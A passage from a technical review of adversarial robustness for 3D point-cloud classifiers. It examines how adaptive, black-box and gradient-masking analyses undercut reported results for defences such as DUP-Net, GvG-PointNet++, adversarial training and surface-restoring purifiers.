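The Carlini-Wagner rows differ mainly in how much of the defence the attacker included. DUP-Net's accuracy is 84.5% when the attacker ignores the defence, 74.7% when the attack includes the upsampler but not the filter, and zero when it includes both. An attacker could honestly describe the second attack as adaptive, since it differentiates through a large part of the defence, but its result is about 75 points too high.

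Fooling PointNet behind PU-Net took a change of 0.71, slightly smaller than the change needed to fool PointNet alone. The upsampler therefore added no measurable protection against an attacker who knows about it, and the whole increase to 1.62 appears to come from the filter. The clouds that defeat the full pipeline also fool undefended PointNet 98.9% of the time, so an attacker who isn't sure whether the defence is on can design the attack as if it were.

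The target of the PGD attacks is less clear. Sun and colleagues list PGD among their adaptive attacks in the set-up but call the same attacks "naïve" in the results, and they name no target function. In each Carlini-Wagner row, the system under attack has the lowest accuracy. In the PGD rows, DUP-Net has the lowest accuracy, except at the largest budget, where all three systems are at zero. That would fit an attack on the full pipeline, but it isn't conclusive, because the gaps are under two points and DUP-Net is already two points lower on clean clouds.

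If the PGD attacks did include the defence, they confirm the Carlini-Wagner result with a second method. If they did not, the result is worse for DUP-Net, because an attacker unaware of the defence could reduce its accuracy to 5.4% by moving no coordinate more than 0.01. This is quite plausible, since changes that small create few outliers for SOR to find, and the review *Beyond Defenses* reports only 14.8% accuracy for SOR under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the upsampler's sensitivity to small changes spread over all the points.

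They compare DUP-Net with ME-Net, an image defence that had also just been broken. ME-Net drops pixels at random and fills them in again with a matrix-completion algorithm. Its designers tested it with BPDA, and it held up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, called that test appropriate for a defence that can't be differentiated. A few months later Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including ME-Net, so using BPDA is evidently not enough to make an evaluation sound. The share of new defences with some adaptive evaluation had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but Tramèr and colleagues observe that researchers often reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

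### GvG-PointNet++ and its gather vectors

*Self-Robust 3D Point Recognition via Gather-Vector Guidance* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its defence on the structure of objects. A network can learn to recognise that a small patch of a clean cloud belongs to the upper part of a bottle, and so estimate where the bottle's centre lies relative to the patch. An attack that makes small local changes leaves the true centre roughly where it was but may spoil these estimates, so a patch that gives a wrong estimate is suspect.

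GvG-PointNet++ builds this check into PointNet++. In the version that Sun and colleagues trained, the last stage of feature extraction produces 128 local features $f_i$, each describing a patch with centre $x_{ci}$. A small network predicts a "gather vector" $v_i$ from each feature, and the patch's estimate of the object's centre is $c_i = x_{ci} + v_i$. The defence keeps the feature only if that estimate lands close enough to the real centre $c_g$:

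$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|c_g - c_i\| < r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classifier receives the products $f_i M_i$, so a rejected feature becomes zero. To make the vectors accurate, training adds a second loss to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda L_{\text{gather}}, \qquad L_{\text{gather}} = \sum_i \|c_i - c_g\|_1$$

Dong and colleagues suggested $r = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 1$, and Sun and colleagues used both values.

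The originally reported gains were moderate. Against an iterated sign-gradient attack aimed at a chosen label, the defence reduced the success rate from 94.37% to 75.69%. Dong and colleagues also reported that it cut the success of Carlini-Wagner attacks by more than 40%.

### Turning the defence's own loss against it

The original evaluation used PGD on $L_{\text{xent}}$ alone as its white-box attack. The attacker knows every parameter of the network, but the attack does not account for the mask. Whenever a perturbation makes a patch's estimate of the centre wrong, the defence sets that patch's feature to zero. The feature then no longer affects the output or passes gradients back, so the attacker loses any progress that depended on it.

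The training loss contains the missing piece. The attacker knows where the centre is, because ModelNet40 clouds are centred on the origin, and $L_{\text{gather}}$ is differentiable. Sun and colleagues therefore maximised

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{xent}} - \beta L_{\text{gather}}$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards a mistake. The second keeps the gather vectors pointing at the centre, so the corrupted features pass the check. The study set the balance $\beta$ between them using a ten-step binary search.

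They also tried maximising $L_{\text{gather}}$ by itself, an objective that doesn't depend on the object's class. This pushes the estimated centres away from the real one, so the defence discards the features the classifier needs. With $r = 0.08$, the mask removes a feature once its estimate drifts by just 8% of the object's radius. If the mask removes every feature, the classifier receives only zeros, whatever the object was. A system could perhaps refuse to classify a cloud when most of its features fail the check, but that wouldn't stop an attack that optimises $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is designed to make the features pass.

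The table gives the accuracy of GvG-PointNet++ under each objective. The budget $\delta$ is an $L_2$ limit expressed as a typical change per coordinate.

| Budget | $L_{\text{xent}}$ (original) | $L_{\text{adv}}$ | $L_{\text{gather}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 30.6% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.025$ | 21.4% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
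| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$, $\delta = 0.08$ | 25.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| $L_2$, $\delta = 0.16$ | 16.9% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| $L_2$, $\delta = 0.32$ | 15.4% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

At $\delta = 0.16$, adding the defence's own loss, $L_{\text{gather}}$, to the attack objective cut accuracy from 16.9% to 4.4%, and attacking that loss alone cut it to 4.1%. At every $L_\infty$ limit, $L_{\text{gather}}$ alone did at least as well as the combined objective. Sun and colleagues explain that an $L_\infty$ limit lets every point move by the same amount, which is enough to disturb many gather vectors at once, whereas an $L_2$ attack tends to concentrate its changes on a few key points.

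These $L_2$ budgets are very large. Sun and colleagues took the definition from Dong and colleagues, and for 1,024 points it limits the total change to $\delta\sqrt{3 \times 1024}$. At $\delta = 0.16$ the limit is about 8.9, more than five times the change that defeated DUP-Net. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move each point by 28% of the object's radius. At $\delta = 0.32$ each point would move by 55%, which should be enough to turn most objects into something else. Yet the original attack still left 15.4% of clouds correctly classified, and doubling $\delta$ from 0.16 had lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

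Athalye and colleagues list this among the signs that an attack is failing, because a larger budget should bring clearly more success and an unlimited one should reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero. The table contains stronger evidence. On the original objective, the $L_\infty$ attack at $\epsilon = 0.075$ left 1.8% accuracy, while the $L_2$ attack at $\delta = 0.08$ left 25.2%. Yet every cloud that the $L_\infty$ attack found was also available to the $L_2$ attack, because changing no coordinate by more than 0.075 produces a total $L_2$ change of at most $0.075 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 4.2$, which is within the $L_2$ attack's limit of 4.4.

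The difference must come from the search. The $L_2$ attack took 50 steps, each one-fiftieth of the budget, so it could reach the limit only by moving in a straight line. The $L_\infty$ attack took 200 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Part of the original defence's apparent strength therefore came from the short $L_2$ search, and the fall from 16.9% to 4.4% shows that the better objective partly compensated for it. The true robust accuracy at all three $L_2$ budgets is zero or very close to it.

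GvG-PointNet++ kept 17.9% accuracy under the most effective attack at the smallest $L_\infty$ budget. Sun and colleagues give no figure for undefended PointNet++ under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the gather vectors contributed anything to that accuracy. The "100%" success rate they report for their adaptive attacks holds for GvG-PointNet++ only at the larger $L_\infty$ budgets.

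### The same result for image detectors

GvG-PointNet++ is close to a detector, since it learns to recognise the traces of an attack and then discards the affected features. Detectors for images had failed three years earlier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of them and evaded every one by building the detector into the attacker's objective. Against a detector that flags images whose internal features are unlike those of the training set, for instance, they minimised

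$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big)$$

where $\ell$ penalises a failure to fool the classifier and $\ell_2$ penalises an image that looks less typical than the median training image. The subtraction of $\beta L_{\text{gather}}$ from the classification loss does the same job for point clouds.

The least effective of the ten were those that used a second neural network to detect attacks. Carlini and Wagner weren't surprised, because if adversarial examples can fool one network, they can probably fool two. The gather vectors also come from a trained network that an attacker can differentiate.

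One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the objective that had worked against other detectors, and it still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced the failure to badly scaled values in the objective, replaced it with an average over many fixed copies of the randomised network, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to survive an adaptive attack.

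### Does a larger change count as protection?

DUP-Net's filter arguably still gave some protection. The attack on the whole pipeline succeeded every time, but it needed a mean change of 1.62, compared with 0.77 for the bare classifier. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and on that measure DUP-Net did better than several of the detectors they broke. The rows in the table below use different units, so only the ratios are comparable. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 a set of small colour photographs.

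| Defence | Change without it | Change with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Detector on inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Randomised network (MNIST) | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Unusual internal features (MNIST) | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| DUP-Net (ModelNet40) | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.10 |

Whether doubling the size of a change matters depends on how large it was to begin with. On MNIST, a change of about 3.8 begins to be visible. On CIFAR-10, the randomised network forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

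DUP-Net's 1.62, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by about 5% of the object's radius, up from 2.4%. Sun and colleagues found the resulting clouds noisier than those aimed at PU-Net alone but barely distinguishable by eye. They judged this from plots and acknowledge that nobody had measured how much change to a point cloud people will tolerate.

The 1.62 figure is also only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs. It averages the changes that one search found with an approximate gradient, and a better search could find smaller ones. The PGD rows suggest that much smaller ones exist. DUP-Net's accuracy was 5.4% under PGD with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which limits the total $L_2$ change to 0.55 for 1,024 points. That is less than the 0.77 that the Carlini-Wagner attack used against undefended PointNet.

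The Carlini-Wagner attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, as the other attack did. This difference probably explains part of the gap, and the shape of the changes may explain some of the rest. An attacker with an $L_2$ penalty has to do more to keep SOR from deleting the points that move furthest, while an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget mostly avoids this problem. The doubling may therefore measure how well SOR resists one type of attack, and attackers can use others.

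It is fair to claim that DUP-Net roughly doubles the $L_2$ change a known attack needs to produce a chosen label. This is a much weaker claim than 84.5% accuracy, and it is doubtful for attacks that accept any wrong label. PointNet with DUP-Net did no better than PointNet alone at any of the four PGD budgets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud*, which proposes a different network for the same task, describes some earlier defences as too narrow and says others "can be easily bypassed by adaptive attacks".

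## Adversarial training on point clouds

DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ each add a component to a classifier, and an attacker who knows about the component can plan around it. Adversarial training adds no component. It changes the classifier's own parameters by training on adversarial examples, which an attack recomputes against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

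$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(X+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the change to the coordinates and $S$ for the attacker's budget. For each batch of training clouds, the inner step runs an attack, usually PGD, to find changes that maximise the loss. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked clouds.

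Many researchers expected adversarial training to end the cycle of defences and attacks. The network faces attacks on itself throughout training, so the defence already assumes an attacker who knows everything about it. If the attack used in training always found the worst allowed change, a low loss would mean that no allowed change could do much harm, at least on the training objects.

In practice, the inner step is a short search that may miss the worst change. The same drop in training loss can therefore come from a more robust network or from gradient masking, where the search has become worse at finding the network's mistakes.

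In an early attempt at adversarial training on point clouds, Liu and colleagues trained on examples made with a single gradient step. This reduced PointNet's error rate from 39.8% to 7.3% against the same single-step attack, but only from 64.5% to 59.1% against an iterated attack that moves every point the same distance.

### Max, median and sorted pooling

In the 2020 study that broke DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++, Sun and colleagues also examined how much the robustness from adversarial training depends on pooling, the operation that combines the features of all the points. They trained networks on seven-step PGD attacks and tested them against 200-step attacks. The attacker could move each coordinate by up to 0.05. The table gives their results for PointNet on ModelNet40.

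| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max (PointNet's default) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting (SoftPool) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| Sorting (DeepSym, their own) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Their explanation concerns which points receive a gradient. Suppose four points have the values 5, 3, 2 and 0 for some feature. Max pooling outputs 5 and gives a gradient only to the first point, so the network learns nothing about that feature from the others. Sum pooling outputs 10 and gives all four points the same gradient. This is smoother, but the network can't learn to give some values more weight than others, so it separates the classes less well. Attention learns weights, but it gives each point a single weight for all its features, which works little better than a sum.

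Sorting-based pooling ranks the values and learns a weight for each rank. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the output is 3.8 and three of the four points receive a gradient. Max, sum and median pooling are special cases, so training can produce a weighting between them. DeepSym replaces the single set of weights with a five-layer network that processes the sorted list.

Seven-step adversarial training works poorly with median pooling, even though median pooling ought to be robust because moving a few values a long way barely changes a median. Sun and colleagues found that PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss of a network that uses median pooling. Seven steps therefore produce weak training examples, and a longer attack finds adversarial examples that training missed. Robust accuracy with median pooling kept falling even after 1,000 steps, whereas with the other methods it usually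 levelled off after about 200. In another comparison, median pooling had the highest accuracy of all nine methods against a single-step attack (77.6%) and the lowest against a 200-step attack with momentum (14.5%).

DeepSym's best-known result, 47.0%, comes from training on 20-step PGD. That is a real gain over max pooling, which reached about 18.5% in the same experiment, but it shouldn't be compared with the 16.1% in the table. DeepSym's gains were smaller on the other two networks tested. With seven-step training, it beat max pooling by 5.1 percentage points on DeepSets and 9.9 on DSS.

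The 16.1% makes max pooling look worse than it is. A year later, a study with the same lead author, Jiachen Sun, reported 37.9% for PointNet with its usual max pooling, which is higher than DeepSym's 33.6%. The budget and the numbers of attack steps were the same, but the 2020 study had rotated the training objects at random, which makes the task harder, and the later one also changed the learning-rate schedule. DeepSym kept a lead of 13.6 points when the 2020 team removed the rotations, so sorting seems to help when everything else is equal, but training details unrelated to pooling can matter just as much.

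### Solving jigsaws before training

In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) first trained each network on a task that needs no human labels, then trained it adversarially to classify objects. In the most useful task, they cut a cloud into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffled them, and the network had to predict which cube each point came from. The other tasks were predicting how an object had been rotated and reconstructing it from a compressed description.

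The best form of pre-training raised robust accuracy on ModelNet40 from 37.9% to 52.1% for PointNet, from 62.0% to 67.4% for DGCNN, and from 49.1% to 51.3% for PCT, a transformer for point clouds. On ScanObjectNN, a set of objects scanned in real rooms, DGCNN improved from 30.9% to 41.3%. Training on the extra task and classification together was less reliable and often made PCT worse.

Sun and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on good local features. DGCNN computes features from each point's neighbours, and the jigsaw task also encourages a network to focus on small patches. This would explain why DGCNN did best in nearly every test and why the jigsaw task helped more than the others.

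The results were checked with several more attacks, including AutoAttack (a stronger form of PGD) and adversarial clouds computed on copies of the network trained from different random seeds. All of these attacks use gradients, either from the network under attack or from another network of the same design, so they are unlikely to reveal gradient distortion caused by the design itself.

The 2020 study had warned of this in its appendix. It left out PointNet++ and DGCNN because their nearest-neighbour search layers can't be fully differentiated, which was expected to make adversarial training ineffective.

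### When black-box attacks do better

In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) attacked adversarially trained networks without using their gradients, again with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate. The paper mainly presents a defence that cleans clouds with a generative model, but it also contains the most serious evidence against adversarial training on point clouds.

| Attack | Uses gradients | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
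|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| PGD | Yes | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack | Yes | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA | No | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack | No | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

Robust accuracy fell to about 10% or less for DGCNN and PCT, while PointNet still classified more than half of its clouds correctly under both black-box attacks. Because the results differ so much between networks, they are not a finding about adversarial training in general, although the abstract is easy to misread that way.

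SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. It picks a random direction $\Delta$, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and compares the loss a small distance $c$ to either side of the current cloud:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(X + c\Delta) - L(X - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

Averaging many such estimates gives a direction to move in. Nattack also works from outputs, but searches for a whole distribution of successful changes.

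A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run a black-box attack such as SPSA, so the best white-box attack must leave accuracy at least as low as the best black-box attack within the same budget. If a white-box attack leaves accuracy higher than a black-box one does, it has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. On DGCNN, PGD left 67.4% of clouds correctly classified, while Nattack left only 5.4% within the same limits. The problem probably lies in the gradients that PGD follows.

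Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the nearest-neighbour (kNN) layers. DGCNN finds 20 neighbours for every point, then uses their indices to look up their features. The gradient passes through these features but not through the choice of neighbours, so it misses any change in the output that occurs when a small movement replaces one neighbour with another. SPSA can detect such a change because it compares the outputs for two separate inputs.

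This can't be the whole explanation. The attack on SOR also ignores how moving a point changes the selection, yet it works. DGCNN and PCT have the same kNN layers after ordinary training, but the 2021 study's PGD attack cut their accuracy to 3.2% and 2.3%. More likely, adversarial training made use of the kNN layers. It favours any parameters that defeat a seven-step gradient attack, and these layers allow a network to do that without becoming robust. *PointDP* doesn't test this directly, and its three networks differ in more than their use of kNN. An attack that replaced the choice of neighbours with a smooth approximation would help to show whether this explanation is right.

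Random sampling also interferes with adversarial training. PointNet++ and CurveNet pick a subset of anchor points from a random start, and according to *PointDP*, adversarial training on them either fails to converge or fits one random seed. PCT normally samples in a similar way, so the 2021 team replaced its sampling with layers based on kNN to make it trainable. They later blamed kNN for hiding the gradient. *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the published version of *PointDP*, still names gradient masking as the major limitation of adversarial training on point clouds.

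### Which of the earlier results survive

The PGD figures in *PointDP* are identical to the best pre-training results from 2021, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same models. The 67.4% for DGCNN and the 51.3% for PCT are no longer credible as measures of robustness. This removes the main support for the claim that DGCNN is the most robust design and for much of the argument about local features. PointNet's improvement is more credible because the network has no kNN layers, but AutoAttack lowers its figure from 52.1% to 40.5%.

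The pooling results also come from networks without kNN layers. However, DeepSym sorts values, and a nearest-neighbour search is a kind of sorting, so DeepSym might also hide gradients. There is reason to think it hides less than a kNN layer does, because its output doesn't jump when two values swap ranks, as the values are equal at that moment. The output of a kNN layer can jump when two points swap places in a neighbour list, because points that are equally far away may have very different features.

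Sun and colleagues tested DeepSym with three black-box attacks in 2020, allowing 2,000 queries per object. Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 73.1%, compared with 52.5% and 55.4% under two iterative white-box attacks. They took the higher accuracy under black-box attacks as evidence that DeepSym doesn't rely on gradient masking.

But the comparison is informative only when the black-box attack is more successful, because a black-box attack can also fail by being weak. 2,000 queries are few for a cloud with 3,072 coordinates. Median pooling is a counterexample in the study's own table, where it kept between 57.8% and 71.1% accuracy under the same black-box attacks but only 14.5% and 23.3% under the iterated white-box ones. By this test it would have no gradient masking, although the same study had shown that it obstructs gradient attacks. *PointDP* did not retest DeepSym, so 47.0% remains an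 upper limit from one type of attack.

### Training on several attacks

A network that is robust to shifted points may still be vulnerable to other changes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained PointNet on different types of attack and tested each version with white-box attacks.

| Training | Shifting | Adding (Chamfer penalty) | Dropping 200 points |
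|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 49.7% | 41.9% |
| On shifted points | 85.4% | 85.0% | 45.4% |
| On dropped points | 79.8% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| On a mixture | 87.0% | 86.5% | 49.0% |

Training on shifted points also protected the network well against added points, but hardly at all against dropped ones. This makes sense, since learning to tolerate slightly misplaced points doesn't teach a network to handle missing parts. The mixture combined shifted, dropped and blended clouds, and the training procedure chose among them according to how well the network was performing. It had the best average accuracy of the four, 77.4%, but still misclassified half the clouds when the attacker dropped points. Li and colleagues report the lowest accuracy alongside the average, which makes this weakness easy to see.

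The figures for shifting are probably too high, because ordinary PointNet kept 55.6% accuracy here, whereas Xiang and colleagues' original point-shifting attack had succeeded every time. According to *ART-Point* (2022), earlier adversarial training dealt only with shifted or removed points, and defending against rotated objects took a new attack and a new round of training.

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to cover all three basic types of attack. Their hybrid training divides the objects in each class into equal parts and applies a different attack to each: adding 200 points, dropping 300, or shifting points by PGD with a budget of 0.20. They add the altered clouds to the training set. They tested eight networks against eleven attacks and reported an average accuracy of 83.45%.

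That average is for a larger system that also runs SOR and a network that rebuilds the object's surface. Hybrid training alone averaged 79.35%, and networks with no defence averaged 67.06%. Undefended networks usually score close to zero against white-box shifting attacks, so a 67% average means the attacks in this benchmark were weak.

The attacks were weak because they were static. Ji and colleagues computed every attack on their own undefended PointNet, then tested the eight networks on the results. They reasonably argue that real attackers rarely have access to a model's parameters. But an attack computed on one network often fails on another even without a defence. The plain shifting attack, for example, lowered the accuracy of undefended DGCNN only from 89.4% to 88.7%. The 83.45% therefore measures how well the system handles attacks meant for a different network.

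The results for individual attacks are more useful than the average, though some look unreliable. For four of the eight networks, not including PointNet, the hybrid-training figures against two attacks match those of another defence to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

| Attack on PointNet | Used in training | No defence | SOR | Hybrid training | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
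| PGD | Yes | 34.3% | 42.1% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Dropping points | Yes | 59.6% | 57.9% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Adding points | Yes | 71.8% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| kNN attack | No | 45.1% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| SIA (moves points along the surface) | No | 31.4% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| L3A (concentrates on local areas) | No | 45.4% | 63.7% | 50.3% | 75.0% |

Hybrid training helped most against PGD, which was used in training. Against L3A, which was not used, it gained only five points over no defence. The outlier filter (SOR) alone did better than hybrid training on all three attacks left out of training. Much of the full system's success against those attacks therefore comes from SOR and the surface network, and adaptive attackers can already get past SOR.

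Ji and colleagues allowed the attacker a limited number of queries to the defended network, but none of their eleven attacks used any. SPSA needs only such queries, though possibly more than they meant to allow, and it cut the accuracy of adversarially trained DGCNN to 7.8%. Ji and colleagues also set a large budget for shifting points, 0.16 per coordinate. In the 2021 experiments, the accuracy of adversarially trained PointNet without pre-training under white-box PGD fell from 63.2% at a budget of 0.02 to 25.1% at 0.06. Ji and colleagues trained with a larger budget, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but their hybrid-trained network would be very unlikely to keep its 80.2% accuracy at 0.16 against an attack computed on the network itself.

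Many researchers turned to purification partly because adversarial training transfers poorly to new attacks, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024). A purifier learns what clean objects look like, so its designers don't have to choose in advance which attacks to train on.

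## Restoring the surface before classification

DUP-Net fills gaps with new points close to the surviving ones, which helps little when an attacker has removed a whole part of an object or bent its surface. From 2020 onward, researchers built purifiers that learn what whole objects look like and use this to redraw an attacked cloud. Most scored well against static attacks, but the adaptive tests are fewer and weaker, so it is harder to say how much protection they give.

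### Moving points onto a learned surface

In *IF-Defense*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020) used an implicit function, a network $f_\theta$ that takes any location in space and returns the probability that it is inside the object. The surface is where that probability equals a threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.2. An encoder compresses the input cloud into a latent code $z$, a list of numbers that determines which shape the network produces. They trained the network only on clean shapes, so it tends to produce plausible objects even when the input is damaged.

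The defence runs SOR, computes $z$ from the remaining points, and then moves the points themselves to minimise

$$\sum_i L_{ce}\big(f_\theta(z, x_i), \tau\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)} \|x_i - x_j\|\, e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/h^2}$$

The first term pulls each point towards the learned surface, and the second pushes crowded points apart. The optimiser takes 200 steps. A simpler version builds a mesh from the learned surface and samples new points from it, but this can lose thin parts. In one example, a chair's mesh had no legs, and PointNet labelled the result a monitor. Moving the original points avoids this. Where the learned surface lacks a part, the first term has almost no gradient, so the points there stay in place.

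The defence reduced ordinary classifiers' accuracy on clean clouds by up to 5%, so Wu and colleagues retrained each classifier on a mixture of clean and restored clouds. Their results for PointNet follow. The LG-GAN attack uses a neural network to generate whole adversarial clouds.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 87.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
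| Shifting points | 0.0% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| Adding points (Chamfer penalty) | 0.0% | 82.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| kNN attack | 8.5% | 76.6% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| Dropping 200 points | 40.2% | 42.6% | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| LG-GAN | 4.4% | 34.9% | 35.8% | 48.1% |

IF-Defense helps most against dropped points, where the network can extend a damaged object into its missing part. Against added points, it depends heavily on the filter that runs before it, SOR, which attackers already knew how to evade. Without SOR, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 63.1% on PointNet and from 84.2% to 48.6% on DGCNN.

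The attackers in the table knew nothing about the defence. Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for an attacker who knows about it. Its objective pushes the latent code away from that of the clean cloud and pushes points off the clean surface. Under this attack, accuracy was 65.9% on PointNet and between 60% and 64% on three other networks.

That objective does not include the classifier. It rewards any distortion of the shape, so the search may use its budget on changes that don't affect the label. Wu and colleagues chose it because they considered SOR and the 200-step optimisation impossible to differentiate, but an attacker using BPDA wouldn't need to differentiate them exactly.

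In the 2022 study that introduced the lattice classifier, Li and colleagues ran JGBA on PointNet with IF-Defense, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 5.4%. JGBA was designed to defeat SOR, so it apparently succeeded without modelling the learned surface. In the same test, DUP-Net's accuracy was 1.1%, far below the roughly 20% implied by the paper's abstract.

### AdvPC, an attack that survives reconstruction

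An attacker can prepare for a defender's purifier without having a copy of it. In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from it. They trained it on clean objects, so its output tends to look like a clean object even when the input doesn't, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for many purifiers.

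AdvPC looks for a change $\Delta$ that fools the classifier $F$ both before and after the autoencoder $G$ has rebuilt the cloud:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; (1-\gamma)\, \ell\big(F(X+\Delta)\big) + \gamma\, \ell\big(F(G(X+\Delta))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the Carlini-Wagner penalty, and the attack searches using PGD. With $\gamma = 0$ this is an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier. Raising $\gamma$ puts more weight on changes that reconstruction preserves. A few stray points add little to the second term because they have little effect on the autoencoder's output, but a slight change to the overall shape can survive reconstruction.

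Hamdi and colleagues designed AdvPC to transfer to other networks and get past simple defences. They report that it improves on earlier attacks by up to 40% in transfer and up to 38% against defences such as SOR and DUP-Net. AdvPC is only loosely adaptive, because the attacker expects some reconstruction but takes the gradient from their own autoencoder, not the actual defence. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PointNet with IF-Defense was 80.7% accurate under AdvPC, which was lower than under the kNN attack but far above the 5.4% under JGBA.

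### Turning the cloud into an image

The lattice point classifier (LPC) of Li and colleagues replaces the coordinates altogether. It projects each point onto a plane tiled with triangles and describes the point by its weights on the three corners of the triangle it lands in. Averaging these weights over the cloud gives an image, which an ordinary image network classifies. Li and colleagues call the classifier "declarative" because the projection is the solution to an optimisation problem:

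$$\tilde{x}_i \in \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i - Bz\|^2 + \phi(z)$$

The columns of $B$ are the corners of the lattice, $z$ holds the weights, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of allowed weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The version of the classifier that is most accurate on ModelNet40 records only which corners have non-zero weight. All points inside a triangle then give the image network the same input, so moving a point slightly within its triangle has no effect.

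The projection resembles rounding and can absorb only movements smaller than a triangle. If an object of radius 1 fills most of the 456-pixel-wide image, a triangle is roughly 0.005 across. The attacks had a budget of 0.1, enough to move a point across about twenty triangles, so the projection can't have absorbed the whole change.

LPC scored 89.51% on clean clouds, and neither a single-step gradient attack nor JGBA changed that score. Two versions with other image networks also each kept the same score in all three conditions, and the attacks' success rate was 0.00% throughout. Even random changes of up to 0.1 should alter at least a few of 2,468 predictions. Most likely the gradient was zero or missing and the clouds barely moved.

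Two other results in the same paper support this reading. When targeted attacks succeeded against LPC, they usually did so within the first few of 500 iterations, which means their success depended mostly on the random starting point. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of LPC's strength. They also tried isometry attacks, which transform the whole object without changing the distances between its points, as a rotation does. A black-box version fooled LPC 99.54% of the time when LPC had been trained without random rotations. Training with rotations cut this to 67.33%, and a white-box attack, which could use gradients, fooled LPC on none of the remaining clouds.

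The follow-up paper, *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), came close to demonstrating the problem directly. It tested three other ways of making the image. The simplest drops one coordinate and rounds the other two down to whole pixels. Its accuracy was 91.02% both with and without a single-step attack. The second renders a shaded picture and was also unaffected, at 88.30%. The third draws the cloud as a graph and stores the original coordinates as pixel brightness. The attack cut its accuracy from 84.97% to 24.76%.

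To find out why, they encoded the coordinates as brightness in the simple projection, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 35.7%. They concluded that the coordinates had let the attack bypass the defence. A description less favourable to the defence is that the attack started to work as soon as it had a usable gradient. The altered classifier also sees more information than the original, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original has the same adversarial examples. Replacing the original's rounding with the identity on the backward pass would test this more directly.

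### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models offered a different way to restore a cloud. These models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to clean data. To purify an attacked cloud, a defender adds some noise and then uses the model to remove it. The added noise should mask the attacker's small, careful changes while leaving the overall shape visible.

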